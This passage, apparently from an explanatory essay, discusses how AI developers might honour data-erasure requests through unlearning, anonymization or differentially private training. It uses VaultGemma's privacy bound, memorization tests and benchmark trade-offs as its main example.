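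Other researchers answer part of the criticism by narrowing the goal. Triantafillou and colleagues define untraining as removing only the influence of particular examples, so a model that still guesses correctly from other data has not failed. Bogen and colleagues similarly accept that removal from the training data may be enough for people who object that nobody asked for their consent, even if the model can still make inferences about them. That would not satisfy someone whose complaint is that strangers keep phoning her.

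*Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) argues that a developer could satisfy an erasure request by anonymizing the person's data instead of removing it, because the GDPR does not cover anonymous data. That is legally correct, but replacing Nuala's name and number in the training files does not change a model that has already memorized them. To call the model anonymous, the developer would have to meet the EDPB's test.

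The CNIL warns developers that once unlearning improves, they may have to grant requests they can refuse today. The EDPB's draft guidelines likewise leave unlearning for the longer term. Tying developers' duties to the state of the technology is workable, but it gives them little reason to pay for better unlearning themselves.

### Limiting memorization in advance

A developer can also train the model with differential privacy, which has an exact definition. Let *M* be the training procedure, *D* a dataset and *D′* the same dataset with one record left out. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible results,

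Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* exchanged. A small ε means that the results are almost equally likely with and without the record. The number δ allows for a tiny probability that the limit fails. Formal definitions of unlearning use the same inequality to compare an unlearned model with a retrained one.

Differentially private training limits how far any one passage can move the weights in each step, then adds random noise. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained this way from the start, with ε at most 2 and δ about one in nine billion.

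Since e² is about 7.4, including one record in the training data can make any outcome at most 7.4 times as likely. If a model trained without Nuala's contact page would produce her number once in ten million attempts, a model trained with it would do so at most about 7.4 times in ten million. The bound also limits membership inference, so a tester who starts with even odds that the page was in the training data can become at most about 88% sure that it was.

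VaultGemma's guarantee, however, covers a passage rather than a person. It treats each sequence of 1,024 tokens as a record and counts repeated sequences separately. Triantafillou and colleagues note that the bound weakens from ε to *k*ε for *k* records.

| Sequences containing Nuala's number | Bound on ε | Highest possible rate of producing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 in ten million |
| 3 | 6 | about 1 in 25,000 |
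| 7 | 14 | about 1 in 8 |
| 9 or more | 18 or more | no limit |

When her three pages are in three sequences, the bound still rules out a model that completes her number in 3 of 100 attempts. But VaultGemma's developers sampled some documents up to seven times, so even one page might not have that protection, and a number in the footer of every page of a site would have none. These are worst cases, and the real risk is probably far lower. The developers gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training passages and compared its next 50 with the original. They found no memorization, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they tested showed some.

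Differential privacy reduces a model's quality. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four standard tests for VaultGemma, Gemma 3 (a Google model of the same size) and the largest GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (finishing everyday descriptions) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
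| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Gemma 3 also benefited from newer training methods, so privacy explains only part of the gap. The developers estimate that private training is about five years behind ordinary training. Private training also took more computing, since the reported settings amount to roughly four passes through 13 trillion tokens.

VaultGemma fell furthest behind Gemma 3 on general knowledge, probably because many trivia answers appear in few places, just as a treasurer's phone number does, and the training procedure cannot distinguish the facts users want from the ones they don't. Developers of leading chatbots are unlikely to accept such a loss.

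It takes less computation to train an ordinary model on the open web and use differential privacy only when fine-tuning it on sensitive files. This protects the people in those files. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model private creates a false sense of security, because whatever it memorized from the web, including Nuala's three pages, remains in the model.
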